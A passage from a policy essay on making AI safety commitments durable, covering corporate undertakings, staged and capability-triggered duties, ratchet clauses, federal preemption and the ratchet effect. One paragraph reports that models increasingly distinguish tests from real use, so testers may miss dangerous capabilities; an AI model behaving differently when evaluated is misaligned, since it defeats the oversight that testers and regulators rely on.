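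OpenAI can't drop the undertakings on its own. It would presumably have to persuade both attorneys general to accept a change or risk a lawsuit from them. Members of the public generally can't sue to enforce a charity's duties, and because both attorneys general are elected, a future one may care less about the undertakings. Still, a company that must tell a public official before changing its governance can't easily do so unnoticed, and in this respect OpenAI's arrangement seems more durable than Anthropic's.

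### What a stock listing adds

Anthropic is the first frontier AI company to list its shares, and OpenAI may follow as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Securities law lets investors in listed companies sue if they lost money because of a materially false statement. If a company tells investors it commissions outside tests but doesn't, they may have a claim, whereas only the attorney general could act under SB 53.

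Regulators also read the documents. The lawyer who compared Anthropic's drafts noticed that it had replaced a projected figure for revenue per employee with a historical one, and he infers that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked for such edits. This is an informed guess, because the commission had not yet published its letters. The edit also concerned a business claim, and the commission's staff have much less practice checking claims about AI safety.

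Listing can also make it easier for stockholders to sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties. In Delaware, they can do so only if they hold at least 2% of its shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's market value at the end of its first trading day was about $1.3 trillion, so 2% was worth about $26 billion, and far more people can gather $2 million in shares. They would rarely win, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it.

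Securities law does little to prevent rollback. It penalises companies for making false statements about a rule, but not for openly weakening it. Investors must also show that they lost money, which is difficult if dropping a safeguard made the shares rise. The risk of lawsuits may also lead companies to promise less. Anthropic already tells investors that its structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That warning probably helps safety a little, because investors who later complain about a costly delay can't claim they weren't warned.

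### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

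The accord and OpenAI's 2025 commitments are both public promises to officials. But the attorneys general had legal authority over OpenAI's nonprofit before they negotiated, and could have gone to court to oppose the restructuring. A company that dismisses its auditor under the accord faces embarrassment and perhaps an angry president. That may be enough to deter companies while the president cares about the subject, but his successor may not care about it.

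The signatories could make part of the accord enforceable without new legislation. Any signatory that SB 53 covers could copy the promise of an external auditor into its framework, and California's attorney general could then penalise it for not having an auditor. The company could still remove the promise, but it would have to publish its reasons.

### One duty at three levels

Suppose a rule requires a developer to commission outside testing of each new frontier model before release. Illinois' SB 315 imposes a roughly similar duty, according to CSIS.

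| Where the duty stands | Steps to remove it | Shortest realistic time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework under SB 53 | Management drafts a change, the board approves it if company policy requires that, and the company publishes the new text with a justification | Days |
| Corporate charter in Delaware | The board votes for an amendment, the company notifies stockholders, holders of most of the votes approve it, and the company files it with the state | A month or two |
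| Illinois statute | A legislator introduces a bill, each house reads it on three different days and passes it, and the governor signs it | Weeks, but usually much longer |

At a company with Anthropic's structure, the Trust's four directors could block the charter amendment at the board vote, and the founders could block it at the stockholder vote. Public investors could not block it at either vote, so the amendment would pass and remove the duty if the Trust's directors and the founders agreed to it.

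If each party whose consent is needed to roll back a rule has a 50% chance of giving it in any year, independently of the others, the framework's yearly risk of rollback is 50%, because only the company's leaders must consent. The charter's risk is 25%, because the board and the founders must both agree, and the statute's is 12.5%, because it takes two houses and a governor to repeal it. But Congress could also displace the statute, and a court could strike it down. If each of these has a 5% chance of happening in a given year, the statute's yearly risk rises to about 21%, not far below the charter's.

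The numbers in this example are invented, and the consents are rarely independent. Two of Anthropic's directors are also founders, and when one party controls both houses and the governorship, as in Colorado, getting three consents may be little harder than getting one. The example also leaves out non-enforcement, which can end the Illinois duty in practice without any of these steps.

A drafter can split a duty between levels. The statute could require testing before release by an evaluator the developer does not control, and leave the methods to an agency or the developer's framework. Testers could then replace an outdated method in weeks, but a developer that wanted to stop outside testing would still have to persuade the legislature.

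## Writing commitments that take effect in stages

A drafter can also write a staged commitment, whose duties take effect step by step. Each stage starts on a set date, as in the EU's AI Act, or once some condition holds, as in companies' if-then commitments. This date or condition is the stage's trigger.

### Why stages can help a rule last

One argument for starting small comes from climate policy. *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012) describes problems in which time is running out, the people causing the problem are also trying to solve it, no central authority is strong enough to impose a solution, and governments keep putting off the costs. The paper recommends looking for measures that are hard to reverse from the start, gain support over time and gradually cover more people. According to the International Public Policy Association,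 Cashore has since called such policy levers "easy to pull" but "hard to reverse".

For AI, an easy first step might be to require companies to record who opens the files that contain a model. This costs little, and after a year a company has the software and staff to do it, so repeal would save almost nothing. However, Levin and colleagues illustrate their idea but do not test how often small measures grow, and a small measure can also stay small.

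Staging also makes agreement easier, because people who disagree about when a dangerous model will arrive can still accept the same trigger. Holden Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer suggests figures for its weapons example of an attacker with perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a better than 10% chance of success. But people who doubt the danger can agree easily only while the trigger seems remote. If a model gets close to it, they learn what they will have to give up and have a new reason to oppose the commitment.

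Companies and regulators also need time to learn. Karnofsky's primer sketched a path from voluntary commitments, through industry standards and outside audits, to regulation perhaps two or so years later. California moved faster than he expected, making safety frameworks compulsory about a year after he wrote this. But it has so far let developers decide what goes in them, which is the part he thought needed practice.

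### Why later stages are the easiest to remove

A stage that hasn't taken effect has opponents but few defenders. Companies can already estimate what it will cost them, but no auditor earns fees from it and no official is employed to enforce it. Companies that haven't yet paid to comply also have no reason to insist that their rivals comply. Lawmakers postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems and replaced Colorado's AI Act before businesses had to comply with either, and Anthropic dropped security standards for models it had not yet built.

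A pending rule can disappear even when the companies it would bind accept it. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and how they protected their models from theft. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. None of these companies objected to the basic idea, although some conservatives disputed the proposal's legal basis. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

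The risk of removal accumulates each year, so the latest stages are the least likely to take effect. If that risk is 20% a year, a stage due in four years has only a 41% chance of taking effect. Drafters should therefore use the early stages for measures that would be worth having even if the later stages never took effect.

### Dates and capability triggers

If a commitment takes effect on a set date, everyone can tell when it applies, and companies can plan for it. But the date may come before anyone knows how to comply, or long after the danger the commitment was meant to address. A capability trigger avoids this problem by imposing the requirement only when a model is dangerous enough to justify it, but someone must test the model and interpret the results.

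The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends capability triggers more for disasters that people can prevent in advance than for harms that build up through many small incidents. Those harms may occur without any single model crossing a capability threshold, so a date would be a better trigger for them.

A drafter can have a stage start on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2029, or when a model reaches a stated capability, whichever comes first. A developer that avoided testing for the capability could then delay the duty only until that date.

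### Who decides, and what happens if the evidence is unclear

Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) describe two cases from that year. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks, and Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Newman and colleagues argue that government, academics and civil society should help set and oversee such thresholds. To their credit, both companies disclosed what they had found, but both also released the models. These cases therefore don't show whether a company would declare that it had crossed a threshold if that meant shelving a product.

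An outside evaluator that the developer can't dismiss has less reason to avoid that conclusion. A government agency has more authority but may be slow or reluctant to act. The drafter can have the evaluator make the finding and let the agency overrule it only in writing and within a fixed time.

The evidence is likely to be unclear because of how the tests work. The ideal experiment would test whether novices could make a weapon with a model's help, but no one can run it safely. Researchers can use harmless laboratory tasks instead, but these are slow and expensive, so most tests have been simpler, such as questions about biology. A model that fails the questions probably can't coach a novice, but one that passes may not be able to either, for instance if it memorised the answers. Once models pass all the easy tests, researchers can't rule out the danger, but they haven't confirmed it.

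Reassuring test results have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a tester may miss a dangerous capability. They also report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. These companies treated doubt as a reason for caution, but they could still release their models. A company facing years of delay might interpret the same results differently.

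The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends a buffer, so that safeguards begin when tests suggest a model is near the dangerous capability. Google's early warning threshold is one example. A buffer gives developers time to prepare, but some harmless models will also trigger the safeguards.

### Automatic stages and how far ahead to write them

If the next stage starts automatically, its opponents have to stop it, instead of its supporters having to win a new decision. Dodd-Frank's bonus rules never took effect because regulators did not finish writing them.

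Lawmakers can still roll back stages that take effect automatically. The EU and Colorado duties were set to start on fixed dates, but lawmakers stopped that by changing the law, which they had to do in public. An automatic stage also needs rules that companies can follow when it starts, so a statute can supply a fallback standard that applies if the agency has not written a better one.

Deciding how much detail to write in advance is harder. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compares early if-then commitments to a "minimum viable product", a basic version that a company releases and then improves. He warns that fully mature research on AI risk could easily take decades. He would rather critics check how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list open questions and eventually answer them, than fault early versions for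 lacking rigour.

This approach makes mistakes easier to correct but commitments less durable. When everyone expects frequent revisions, outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a retreat. A drafter can reduce this problem by setting the goal of a distant stage now, such as keeping out state-backed thieves, and choosing the methods later. Critics would then notice if someone weakened the goal while claiming to update the methods.

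### Triggers that age

Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 53 both used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations to identify the models that matter most. This threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but training compute doesn't measure what the model can do.

If the computing needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026. A model with that capability would fall far below the threshold, so the law would weaken without anyone changing it. Cheaper computing would meanwhile let more companies train models above the threshold, including some whose models pose no unusual danger, and these companies would have a reason to oppose the law.

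Thresholds based on money also become outdated. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that this would have made the threshold more or less obsolete. The $6 million excludes earlier experiments, so costs fell less than the comparison suggests, but legislators would still have needed a new bill to update the threshold.

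Winter and Bullock want an agency to define which models the law covers and to revise the definition regularly. They acknowledge that this could leave startups unsure whether the law applies to them. An earlier version of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and legislators probably added the cost figure to reassure startups that they would not be covered. An agency with the power to lower a threshold quickly could usually also raise it quickly.

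California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but the updates take effect only if legislators vote for them. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations without new legislation, although Parliament and the Council may object.

An outdated threshold can still be useful. Transformer's *California’s surprisingly good AI policy report* quotes a 2025 draft in which the state's expert advisers called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". A law could use computing power only to decide which developers must test their models, and use the test results to decide which safeguards they need. An outdated threshold would then do less harm, if legislators initially set it low enough.

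### A three-stage duty to protect model weights

Consider an invented law that requires developers to protect their model weights in three stages.

| Stage | Duty | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List every copy of the weights, record who opens them and report thefts | 1 July 2027 |
| 2 | Protect the weights from organised criminals and dishonest employees | 1 July 2028 |
| 3 | Protect the weights from state-backed thieves, and stop using the model until this is possible | The model raises the share of novices who complete weapons-related laboratory tasks by at least 15 percentage points |

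In a discretionary draft, the agency "may" start stage 2 once it finds that companies can reasonably comply. It may start stage 3 if it finds that a model has met the trigger.

In a draft whose stages take effect automatically, stage 2 starts on its set date, and the law includes a fallback standard. Stage 3 starts 90 days after a developer's first trial of a new model, unless an evaluator chosen by the agency has ruled out, with 95% confidence, a 15-point increase. The developer may not make new copies of the weights during those 90 days.

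Now suppose that researchers run the trial in March 2029. The tasks are harmless but resemble the hardest steps in making a biological weapon. Of 40 novices who use the model, 9 succeed (22.5%). Of 40 who work without it, 5 succeed (12.5%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is approximately

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.225 × 0.775/40 + 0.125 × 0.875/40) = 0.10 ± 0.165.

The model may therefore raise the success rate by as much as 26.5 points or lower it by as much as 6.5, so researchers can't tell whether it meets the trigger.

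| Date | Discretionary draft | Automatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| July 2028 | The agency is still consulting companies, so only stage 1 applies | Stage 2 starts under the fallback standard |
| March 2029 | The agency can't find that the model meets the trigger, and asks for more research | The 90 days begin, and the developer may not make new copies |
| June 2029 | Nothing has changed | Stage 3 starts, unless a larger trial has ruled out a 15-point increase |

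The same evidence leads to opposite results because the drafts place the burden of proof on different people. The discretionary draft also rewards a developer for running small trials, which rarely prove anything, while the automatic draft gives the developer a reason to run a trial large enough to clear the model.

A serious drawback of the automatic draft is that a harmless model can fail if the trial is too small. Suppose 12.5% of novices succeed with or without the model. The model would pass a trial with 40 people in each group only about half the time, but it would pass one with 150 in each group about 97% of the time. A drafter who places the burden on the developer should therefore allow enough time for a trial of the larger size, and 90 days may be too short.

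A developer facing stage 3 would also have reason to pressure evaluators or lobby legislators, just as Anthropic's staff felt pressure over their risk findings when a finding could force the company to stop. The drafter can lower the stakes by making an unclear result trigger only the cheaper precautions, such as the ban on new copies and tighter limits on staff access. The developer would then have, say, nine months to run a better trial before the expensive duty began. This gives up some protection if the model is dangerous, but it may make legislators less likely to repeal the stage.

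### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a staged commitment for the whole industry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea.

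A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A lower score means better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the scores at which OpenAI saw new abilities. The middle column below converts each score into the geometric average of the probabilities, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

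| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | Abilities that OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities that OpenAI can't yet identify |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is developing a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. He thinks this is urgent because AI could help researchers make fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027.

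OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, sets out two principles for shared standards. AI's intelligence relative to people should be subject to evolving limits, and developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI would judge capability by perplexity and other evaluations, and the test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the model.

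The proposal handles unclear evidence better than many if-then commitments. A developer has to show that its safeguards work before it continues, so doubt counts against going ahead. The proposal also doesn't require anyone to predict which dangerous ability will come next. OpenAI's figures support this choice, because the company did not know in advance which abilities would appear at which scores.

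But perplexity could be a poor trigger on its own. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki himself listed several problems with it. Companies test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity also misses advances outside pretraining (the first main stage of training). Step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. No one knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements may bring larger jumps in ability.

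The problem with reasoning has already occurred. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Mowshowitz still considers the measure useful and quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than computing power because it reflects gains in efficiency.

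The proposal leaves larger gaps in who decides and what counts as success. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the proposal also doesn't define the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI was more specific about verification three years earlier, when its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that an international authority should inspect and audit any project above a certain capability or computing threshold.

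Altman says the limits can increase as confidence in safety measures grows. If developers specify in advance what evidence would justify a higher limit, raising it when they have that evidence is part of the commitment. Without such a standard, a developer could claim to be confident whenever the limit became inconvenient. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, and until someone specifies them, the proposal contains little that a company could violate.

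### Building capacity before imposing duties

Winter and Bullock would write fewer duties now. Under their strategy, which they call "radical optionality", governments should prepare to regulate AI competently while avoiding rules that could slow it down. They assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what its risks will be, and that governments need years to develop the skills to deal with it.

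They want governments to collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models and hire far more experts, and they would spend almost any realistic amount of public money on this. They want the US government to write detailed standards for securing model weights but keep them voluntary, perhaps with compliance as a condition of federal contracts. They also favour if-then rules to keep regulation flexible.

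Their main argument for waiting is that governments predict technology badly and then struggle to change course. In 1992, for example, the US Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Winter and Bullock therefore see the durability of early rules as a danger, while Levin and colleagues want to use it. They disagree partly because Levin and colleagues were writing about climate change, where they could be confident that the world should emit less carbon. Few AI duties are as clearly right.

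But early AI laws have not been very hard to reverse so far, and a government that waits may not get another chance to act. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They use this to argue against blocking state AI laws before a federal replacement exists, but it is also a reason to doubt that Congress would impose strict duties quickly when they became necessary. Giving an agency the authority in advance would help, but without a deadline the agency could choose not to act, as in the discretionary draft above.

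Capacity can also be rolled back. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department abandoned was the kind of light measure that Winter and Bullock recommend. A legislature can cut a testing institute's budget without repealing any rule, and few voters would notice. Winter and Bullock report that Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times as much funding as its US counterpart, so an American institute that had to judge an unclear trial would start with much less money.

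Much of their programme could serve as the first stage of a law, since reporting and testing are cheap and would help officials write the later duties. The remaining dispute is whether to write those later duties now. The case for doing so is stronger when the goal is unlikely to change, as with protecting model weights from theft, than when the duty depends on a particular test. The people who will have to run that test may not yet know whether it works.

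## Writing clauses that allow tightening but not loosening

Officials will want to revise any duty that legislators write early, but legislators can include a ratchet clause, which lets officials tighten a standard but forbids them to loosen it or makes loosening it harder. US energy and environmental laws have contained such clauses for decades, so there is some evidence of how courts enforce them and how governments get around them.

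### The US appliance clause

The US Department of Energy sets minimum efficiency standards for household appliances. Under 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), the Secretary of Energy "may not prescribe any amended standard" that lets a product use more energy or be less efficient. The clause also protects limits on the water that showerheads, taps and toilets use, as Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) explains. The clause doesn't require the department to tighten anything, but a separate provision requires it to review each standard at least every six years.

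The main court case concerned central air conditioners. Their efficiency rating, called SEER, is the cooling a unit delivers over a season divided by the electricity it uses. In 1987, Congress required a rating of about 10, according to the trade magazine ENR. The Clinton administration wrote a new standard of 13, and the department published it on 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush became president. Under Bush, the department delayed the standard and then cut it to 12. For the same cooling, a unit rated 13 uses 23% less electricity than one rated 10, and a unit rated 12 uses 17% less. The cut therefore gave up more than a quarter of the electricity savings.

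Environmental groups, consumer groups and ten states challenged the cut. The two sides disagreed about when the clause starts to prohibit weakening a standard. According to Columbia Law School's *NRDC v. Abraham*, the department claimed that it could choose the date, and could weaken any standard that had not yet taken effect. The challengers argued in *Petitioners Brief NY v. Abraham* that the clause applies as soon as the department publishes a standard in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Second Circuit agreed with the challengers in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004) and restored the rating of 13. Manufacturers had until January 2006 to comply, so the ruling came two years before the weaker standard could have had any effect.

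A clause that locks a standard on publication protects it during the period when AI laws have been most vulnerable. It also lets an outgoing government bind its successor with a rule finished in its last days. That risk was smaller for the air conditioner standard than the dates suggest, because the standard came out of a seven-year public process, according to NRDC's *The Benefits of Reinstating the Clinton Air Conditioner Standard*. NRDC was a party to the case, but a drafter could still apply the point by locking only standards on which the public had, say, six months to comment.

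The judges could easily tell that 12 was a weaker standard than 13. Few AI duties are set as numbers. If a law required "appropriate" safeguards and added a ratchet clause, a developer and its critics could argue indefinitely about which of two safeguards was more appropriate. Ratchet clauses work better for things people can count, such as the hours allowed for reporting an incident, the number of outside audits each year, or the share of attacks that a filter blocks in a set test.

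Outsiders could also sue, which mattered because the department had broken the clause itself and was very unlikely to enforce it. California's SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general, so only that official could enforce a ratchet clause in that law unless legislators also gave others a right to sue.

### Deregulation in 2025

In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed to undo many efficiency standards. According to Legal Planet, the Department of Energy argues that the clause against loosening standards only stops it from going below the levels in the original statute. That reading would let the department return lighting to the requirements of decades ago, before modern lighting existed.

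Legal Planet replies that the clause covers any amended standard that raises energy use. The air conditioner case also counts against the department, because the Second Circuit rejected the weakened rating of 12 even though it was still above the 10 that Congress had set. But that court's rulings bind only the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, so the department could hope for a different ruling elsewhere.

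Congress doesn't have to win this argument to loosen standards, because the clause binds only the department. Also in May 2025, Congress and the president cancelled recent standards for gas tankless water heaters, walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators under the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities cancel recent regulations. The act also forbids an agency to reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless a new law permits it, so US law now hinders tightening the standards for those products.

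### The Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement applies a ratchet to national climate pledges. Each country submits a pledge every five years, and Article 4.3 states that each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last. No court enforces this, and the agreement's compliance committee can't impose penalties.

A pledge can weaken while its headline target stays the same, as Brazil's did in 2020. Brazil repeated its promise to cut emissions by 43% from their 2005 level by 2030, but raised its estimate of the 2005 level from 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes. The promised level for 2030 therefore rose from about 1.2 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Brazil corrected this in 2023, after years of criticism and a change of president.

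A country can also leave the Paris Agreement by giving a year's notice after an initial three-year period. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. The ratchet may encourage countries to leave, because a government that wants to promise a little less has no lawful way to do so as a member. The same could happen with a voluntary AI code. The code can forbid members to weaken their safeguards, but a company under enough pressure will then leave, and may drop its other duties under the code as well.

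### Anthropic's matching promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) always allows tightening but does little to prevent loosening. It records a clarification from April 2026 that the company may take stronger measures than the policy requires, such as pausing development, whenever it thinks fit. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors can also strengthen its safeguards, but the promise applies only while every competitor with a highly capable model is careful. If one of them drops its safeguards, Anthropic may drop its own.

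Anthropic could turn the promise into a ratchet by adding that it will keep any safeguard it adopts this way until it has something at least as protective. The drawback is that Anthropic would probably demand more evidence before matching anyone, since it could no longer easily drop the safeguard.

### The FRONTIER Act and federal floors

A federal law can let states tighten safety rules but not loosen them by setting a floor, a minimum standard that leaves stricter state laws in force. A federal ceiling would override those stricter laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) started close to a ceiling and may become a floor.

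Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a June draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. Unlike SB 53, it would have a new Commerce Department official write minimum requirements for the frameworks. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

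In return, section 9(b) would forbid states to adopt or enforce rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" is unclear. A court might read the clause as sparing laws already in force when Congress acts, such as Illinois's SB 315. But the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law, along with those of California and New York, among the clause's targets. A company could cite that summary when asking a court to strike down the existing laws. The governor of Illinois wants Congress to build on state laws rather than override them, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

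On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaces this clause with a floor, which would override only state laws that are less protective. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not yet released the full text. Ted Lieu, who will be one of the House's Democratic leaders, would reject a ceiling and is drafting his own bill with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

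A Utah bill shows the difference between the two versions. Doug Fiefia's HB 286 failed in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), and he plans to reintroduce it. Suppose he makes it stricter by adding an outside audit every six months.

| Duty in the Utah bill | Could Utah impose it under section 9(b)? | Could Utah impose it above a federal floor? |
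|---|---|---|
| Outside audit every six months (our addition) | No | Yes, because the federal audit is only yearly |
| Published safety plan | No | Only if Utah asks for more than the federal minimum |
| Incident reports to a state office within 15 days | No | Only if this protects people more than the federal duty |
| Plan to protect children who use chatbots | Yes, under an exception for laws that protect minors | Yes, if the exception remains |
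| Right of whistleblowers to sue | Probably, because it falls outside the three areas | Probably |

When federal law sets a floor, the hard question is who decides whether a state law is more protective. Utah's bill would be stricter than the federal one on audits and perhaps weaker on safety plans. A court that compared each law as a whole might strike down Utah's audit requirement along with its safety plan requirement. The drafter can avoid this by having courts compare one duty at a time and by letting each state duty stand until a court finds it weaker than the federal one.

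Technology companies reasonably object that, under a floor, a developer selling across the country would have to follow the strictest state on every subject, and that states may define the same terms differently. According to Keith, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA said at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent rules could be especially expensive for small businesses. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The small-business argument is weak against this bill, whose duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Conflicting definitions are a stronger objection, but Congress could require states to use the federal definitions and still let them set stricter requirements.

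The FRONTIER Act also contains a clause that allows loosening but not tightening. Under section 3(f), the Commerce official could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which developers the law covers, but could not lower them. The official would have to choose thresholds that capture the models that pose a catastrophic risk. As training becomes more efficient, this would often require lower thresholds, which the official could not set.

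Section 9(b) would make this worse, because it protects every company that builds an AI model, including those too small to have federal duties. If the official raised a threshold, some developers would lose their federal duties, and states still couldn't impose new ones. A floor would solve this if the final text clearly let states regulate developers that the federal law doesn't cover.

### Ways round a ratchet

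Officials who can't lower a standard can often weaken it in some other way. President Trump's first administration tried to get around some appliance standards, according to Legal Planet (2025). In 2020, for example, the Energy Department created a separate class for dishwashers that finish within an hour, and at first set no energy or water limits for it. The Biden administration abolished the class in 2022, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that it had not properly justified doing so.

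Officials can also change what they measure. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) switched its ozone standard from a one-hour measurement to an eight-hour one. The D.C. Circuit (2009) held that part of the agency's plan for the switch violated the Clean Air Act's ratchet clause. The same problem could arise whenever an AI regulator replaces one test of dangerous capabilities with another.

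| Way round | Example | What a drafter can write |
|---|---|---|
| Redefine the category | Fast dishwashers, 2020 | A new category keeps the old standard until officials set one at least as strict |
| Change the measure | Brazil's 2005 emissions, 2020 | Officials must publish the old limit in the new units and may not go below it |
| Grant waivers | President Trump exempted dozens of coal plants from a stricter mercury rule for two years, 2025 | Each waiver expires, names its beneficiary and includes the evidence for it |
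| Stop enforcing | Congress cut the fine for breaking fuel-economy standards to zero, 2025 | People whom the rule protects may sue, and the court may order compliance |
| Repeal the clause | Congress cancelled water heater standards, 2025 | Nothing in the statute can prevent this, but a stricter state law can survive it |

Legislators can undo all of these remedies too. The remedies help mainly against agencies and companies, and they force anyone who wants a weaker rule to ask for one in public.

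### Why firms hold back

A ratchet can also make firms behave less safely than they would without it. Suppose a law requires a developer to block 80% of attacks in a standard test, but the developer could block 95% with a better filter. That filter would cost $3 million this year and bring in $4 million of business from cautious customers. Attackers keep learning, so blocking 95% would cost $8 million in every later year.

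| The developer blocks | Next year's standard | Result this year | Result in each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | $0 | $0 |
| 95% | 80%, whatever the developer achieves | +$1 million | $0, because it can return to 80% |
| 95% | 95%, because it equals this year's result | +$1 million | −$4 million |

If the standard stays at 80% of attacks blocked, the developer blocks 95% this year and earns an extra $1 million. If this year's result will become next year's standard, the developer deliberately blocks only 80%. Four times as many attacks then succeed (20% instead of 5%), and the regulator may conclude that 80% is the best anyone can do.

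Economists call this the ratchet effect. They first noticed it in Soviet factories, where managers who beat their production targets received higher ones the next year. Martin Weitzman worked out its size in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). Suppose a firm earns a bonus b for each point by which it beats its target, planners add a share λ of that margin to the next target, and the yearly interest rate is r. An extra point today raises later targets and so reduces later bonuses. After subtracting those losses, the firm's real reward for the extra point is

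b × r / (r + λ).

In Weitzman's model, at an interest rate of 10%, a firm whose next target equals its last result (λ = 1) keeps only 9% of its reward. If planners instead raise the target by a tenth of the margin by which the firm beat it (λ = 0.1), the firm keeps half. Targets in the model can also fall after a bad year. A ratchet clause prevents that, so a firm subject to one has even more reason to hold back.

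The main remedy is to stop a firm's result from determining its own target. The appliance clause mostly avoids the ratchet effect because the department has to consider what is technically feasible and economically justified for a whole type of product. An AI regulator could base each developer's standard on the average result of the other developers, so that a developer's success would not raise its own target. If the average included all five developers in a group, one developer's 15-point improvement would raise its own standard by 3 points.

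There are so few frontier developers that they could all agree to hold back. The leader has some reason not to, because a higher standard costs its rivals more. Japan's Top Runner programme uses this incentive. It bases its standards on the most efficient product on the market and gives other manufacturers several years to catch up. Anthropic's matching promise also avoids the ratchet effect, because the promise depends on what competitors achieve.

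Alternatively, legislators can set the whole schedule in advance, such as 80% in 2027, 85% in 2028 and 90% in 2029. Developers then gain nothing by holding back, but legislators have to guess what will be possible. An outside evaluator can improve the guess by testing how well the best available filter works, whether or not any developer uses it.

### Correcting a mistaken rule

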